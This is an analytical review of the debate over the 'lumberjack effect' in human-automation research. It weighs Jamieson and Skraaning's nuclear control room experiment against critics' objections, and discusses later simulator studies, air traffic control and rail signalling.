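*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) raised five objections to the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in the same journal issue with *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, later took up most of the objections and added others.

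The most important objection is that the fault was in a plant valve and the software never failed. Wickens and colleagues argue that to test the lumberjack effect, the software would have to disappear suddenly, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical state of the plant. Software that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a plant fault, and might help more when it automates more of the work.

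Jamieson and Skraaning reject such a narrow idea of automation failure, and their taxonomy of failures developed from this dispute. When software stops in the middle of a procedure, the operator loses its help, whatever the cause. Endsley disagrees with them on most other points but accepts that the stuck valve represents many real automation failures.

The objection still limits what the experiment can show. Crews get a sign that something is wrong when software stops at a step, but not when it recommends the wrong step, which is when people are most likely to suffer from having left the work to it. The crews could also observe the stuck valve during the first half hour, so they may already have known about the fault in the later phases. Jamieson and Skraaning also classify the result inconsistently. Their 2018 table lists the crews' performance as routine and leaves the column for failures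 empty, whereas the 2020 article presents it as performance after a failure.

Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, although the lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation improves routine performance and worsens performance when the automation fails. This objection is correct but matters less. If more automation clearly did no harm when it failed, the second part of the claim would be wrong even if nobody had measured routine performance.

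An earlier experiment, on a simulator at the French power company EDF, did measure both. People carried out routine procedures more efficiently when these were automated, while the degree of automation had no significant effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. But the statistics in Jamieson and Skraaning's talk imply only six participants. The talk describes them as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another. They worked alone and did not have to use the software.

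### How to measure situation awareness

After each scenario, the operators rated how important a set of process parameters, such as pressures and temperatures, had been. The researchers scored each rating by whether it agreed with that of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues object that this score partly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed at that moment, which is what a crew needs to know when something fails.

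Endsley adds that the operators answered only at the end, when they might have worked out what had happened. An operator who was confused for ten minutes and then understood everything could get a perfect score.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of awareness has been validated well enough for process control, and that critics accept other measures that also rely on operators' memory. They chose their new questionnaire because the usual alternative, pausing the simulator to ask questions, interrupts the work. Their laboratory had previously used eye tracking to see whether operators looked at the important parts of the displays, and those scores correlated moderately with answers to questions asked during pauses. The questionnaire was meant to capture some of the same information with less effort.

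This explains the choice but doesn't remove the problem, because the correlation supports the eye-tracking method and the questionnaire could still measure something else. If no measure of awareness in control rooms is well validated, none of them deserves much weight, including one whose result contradicts the lumberjack effect. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found the opposite result. At a high level of automation, performance was good and workload was lower, but situation awareness was poorer.

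### What eight crews can show

Eight crews are enough to detect only a very large effect. In a simple comparison between the manual condition and the most automated one, the average difference would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the delay caused by automation had a standard deviation of one minute across crews, the average delay would have to be about 70 seconds. The experiment would probably have missed an average delay of 30 seconds, which could matter a great deal in an emergency.

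Jamieson and Skraaning concede that their tests may have had somewhat low power, so they repeated the analysis with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. The effects were still far from significant, with p values of 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance, and they put the power of the new analysis at 0.94. This is a fair answer to the objection that they had too little data. But power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, so the larger analysis could also have missed a smaller effect.

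Endsley also points out that a stuck valve would hardly have surprised a crew the second, third or fourth time. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that they randomised the order of the scenarios, and that the crews did not simply learn the solution, since some never found it and others did not apply it again. Randomising prevents the order from favouring one degree of automation on average, but it cannot make a crew's fourth stuck valve a surprise. On average, only two crews per condition met their first stuck valve in that condition. If people respond worst to their first failure, this experiment had little chance of showing whether automation makes that response even worse.

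Some of Endsley's other points fail. She cited the heavy overlap between the confidence intervals for situation awareness at the four degrees of automation as a reason for doubt, but such overlap is weak evidence against an effect when an experiment tests the same people repeatedly. If operators' scores ranged from 40 to 80 and every operator gained two or three points with more automation, the intervals around the averages would still overlap almost completely. She also wrote that the operators had no competing tasks, but by Jamieson and Skraaning's description they had to follow procedures and diagnose several developing problems at once.

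Endsley argues more broadly that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments without it do not refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction about degrees of automation, which its defenders must either demonstrate in realistic settings or modify. Neither position considers the size of the effect. If automation makes bad responses more likely, a large enough experiment should find more of them, and one that reliably finds almost no increase counts against the claim. Researchers would need to decide before such an experiment how small an increase would be too small to matter.

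A later contribution to the debate proposed using Bayesian statistics, which, unlike an ordinary significance test, can measure evidence that an effect is absent. The main tool is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data are ten times as probable if automation has no effect as they are if it has one.

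However, Bayesian statistics would not have provided strong evidence of no effect in an experiment with only eight crews. The calculation needs an assumption about how large the effect would be if it existed. With one common default assumption, even if the eight crews performed exactly equally well on average in two conditions, the Bayes factor would be only about 3 in favour of no effect, which is weak evidence by the proposal's own classification. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that such assumptions are subjective. An equivalence margin, as used in the driving studies, also requires a judgement, but a plant engineer can make it, for example by deciding that a delay of up to 20 seconds would be acceptable.

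### The operators' own ratings

Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings, which fit the lumberjack effect. The operators were experienced, and the questions were directly about the problem in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lumberjack model makes no prediction about how involved people feel. They add that unfamiliar software, dislike of automation or the experimenters' expectations could have produced the same ratings.

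These explanations are possible, but they apply about as well to the awareness questionnaire, which Jamieson and Skraaning treat as evidence. The ratings changed more with the degree of automation than the awareness scores did. They are good evidence that operators found the more automated procedures harder to work with, but weak evidence that they would have handled a failure badly, since measured performance did not get worse. People who notice that they are losing track of the situation may work harder to keep up. If so, the harm from automation would appear first in the ratings and only later, in a longer or busier emergency, in performance.

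Researchers looked for such lapses more directly in a 2009 study. Automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators watched for problems and helped when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop, and classed 17 of 144 cases as probable. After plant experts had examined these 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance were absent. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had no condition with less automation, so it cannot show whether there would have been fewer such cases if the operators had controlled more of the plant themselves.

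Of the five objections, those about the kind of failure and the awareness measure most weaken the claim that the experiment contradicts the lumberjack effect. The objection about statistical power can be partly answered. The remaining result is modest but useful. With licensed crews and a plant fault that stopped the software, more automated procedures did not make performance detectably worse. This supports Jamieson and Skraaning's advice to be cautious about applying the laboratory predictions to complex work, but not their stronger view, quoted by Wickens and colleagues, that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

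### Students and former operators in the same tasks

Such experiments are small because licensed operators are expensive and hard to recruit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which judges the safety of control room designs, has studied how far students can replace operators in experiments. Much of its guidance on human factors is based on research from fields such as aviation and the military, and may not apply to nuclear plants.

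*Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes two large experiments from this programme. University students played the role of reactor operators in a simplified simulator. They checked whether readings were as expected, detected changes on a display, and operated controls. Detection was always the most difficult task and produced the highest workload, whether the students used a desktop computer or a touchscreen.

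The Commission then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played the crew's supervisor to keep the sessions comparable. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* that these operators' workload responses were similar to those of novices, with some differences in detail. This suggests that detection is the most demanding of the three tasks for operators too. It is weaker evidence that checking and operating controls rank in the same order for both groups, because the two tasks are close in workload and their order could be reversed even if the overall responses were similar.

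The researchers designed the comparison to favour agreement between students and operators. They reduced the number of controls on the students' panels by 43 per cent, so that the panels would be about as complex for students as the full ones are for operators, and chose tasks that depend on rules and practised skills. Students cannot diagnose a leak from a pattern of readings, so the agreement doesn't extend to diagnosis, which matters most in an unexpected failure. A similar ordering of tasks by workload also would not show that automation affects students and operators in the same way.

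Volume 6 of the series, by Watkins and colleagues, examined automation. Participants worked as reactor operators in a crew of three and followed emergency procedures using software with one of two intermediate degrees of automation. In management by consent, the software acts only after the operator approves. In management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it.

More automation did not consistently reduce workload, and its effect depended on how workload was measured. In some scenarios, management by exception increased participants' sense of time pressure and their overall workload ratings, particularly in the simpler tasks. Software that acts without waiting for approval may force operators to work at its pace instead of their own. However, participants also responded faster to their main and secondary tasks in some conditions with more automation. A fast response to a secondary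 task usually means that a person has attention to spare, so automation helped by this measure.

Participants who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two degrees of automation.

These results are evidence against a simple rule that more automation means less work, which was already one of the meta-analysis's weaker findings. They are weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect as a whole, because the two degrees of automation were close together. Moving from paper procedures to management by exception would be a larger change. Watkins and colleagues cite a study by Jou and colleagues in which introducing automation reduced both workload and errors during a reactor shutdown.

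### When highlighting fails

Laboratory results do not always follow the lumberjack pattern. Bowden and colleagues had 192 people prevent conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task. The lower degree of automation highlighted possible conflicts and left people to resolve them, while the higher degree resolved conflicts by itself. Each person experienced only one automation failure, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

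| Automation provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, people also noticed the failure of the higher automation 23.6 seconds sooner. (If the four groups were equal in size, a difference of eight points is only about four people, so the gain in speed is the more convincing of the two.)

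People missed the failure far more often when the system only highlighted conflicts than when it had the higher degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect would predict. They seem to have relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look, so they paid little attention to a conflict that was not highlighted. Similarly, readers using the older mammogram software missed many cancers that it had not marked. The harm from a failure may therefore depend less on how much the machine does than on whether people still have their own reason to look at the right place.

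The stuck valve also fits this explanation, because software that stops at a step draws the crew's attention to the problem even at a high degree of automation. An experiment could test the explanation by having procedure software either stop at a failed step or wrongly report it as complete, at both a low and a high degree of automation. If attention is what matters, the kind of failure should have a larger effect than the degree of automation.

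### Control rooms in service

None of these results comes from a working plant, where operators may spend years with software that has never been wrong.

Accident records are the usual evidence that the effect exists outside the laboratory. Endsley classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents collected by Gawron and judged that 58 per cent involved operators who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation. These cases confirm that professionals have the problem, but accident records can't show that a higher degree of automation makes it worse.

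The nuclear industry has had one disaster that allows a rough comparison, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that struck several similar reactors at Fukushima. In Roth's account, the outcomes differed partly because of how automatic components and their logic interacted. But because the reactors were similar, the comparison shows more about how a particular failure unfolds than about the degree of automation.

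A field study would first need a way to rank workplaces by their degree of automation, which has proved difficult. Several airlines taught their pilots to think of cockpit automation as a simple ladder of levels, according to the FAA working group's report, as quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning. The airlines dropped this after some experience, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in many ways that don't fit a single order. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, nobody said yes.

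Jamieson and Skraaning had the same trouble with data from a 1998 simulator study. Plant experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this by counting automatic and manual actions, or by adding up how long they lasted, they could get almost any classification they liked. They suspect that the degree of automation is an abstraction that does not exist in real work.

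That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A plant that replaces paper procedures with software that carries out the steps has clearly increased its automation, even if it may be impossible to say whether a refinery is more automated than a power station. Researchers could compare how crews in the same control rooms respond to failures before and after such a change, without ranking different kinds of plant.

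If operators missed 10 per cent of the relevant failures before the change and 20 per cent afterwards, a study would need about 200 failures from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If ten control rooms each had five such failures a year, collecting them would take four years before the change and four years after it. The study would also have to find the failures that operators missed, for example by comparing the plant's recorded data with the software's log. The Commission already collects data on licensed operators from training scenarios in a database called SACADA. Training sessions could supply larger samples much sooner, though the crews would again be expecting trouble.

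Railways may provide better evidence. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015) compared three levels of automation in a simulation of rail signalling, in which the highest level set routes for trains from the timetable. Workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption, and differences in performance between signallers were smallest at the highest level. Like the stuck valve, though, the disruption to the trains was not a failure of the automation.

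Signalling centres set routes all day, so even a small share of wrong or missing routes would produce many cases. Researchers could use these cases for a test that no simulator can provide. They could compare centres before and after route setting was automated, and measure how long signallers took to correct a wrong route and how much delay it caused. They would have to compare similar traffic, because a mistake at a busy junction delays more trains regardless of who or what set the route. If automation shortened delays on ordinary days but lengthened them after wrong routes, the lumberjack effect would have held in real operations. If signallers corrected wrong routes as fast as before, that would be evidence against it.
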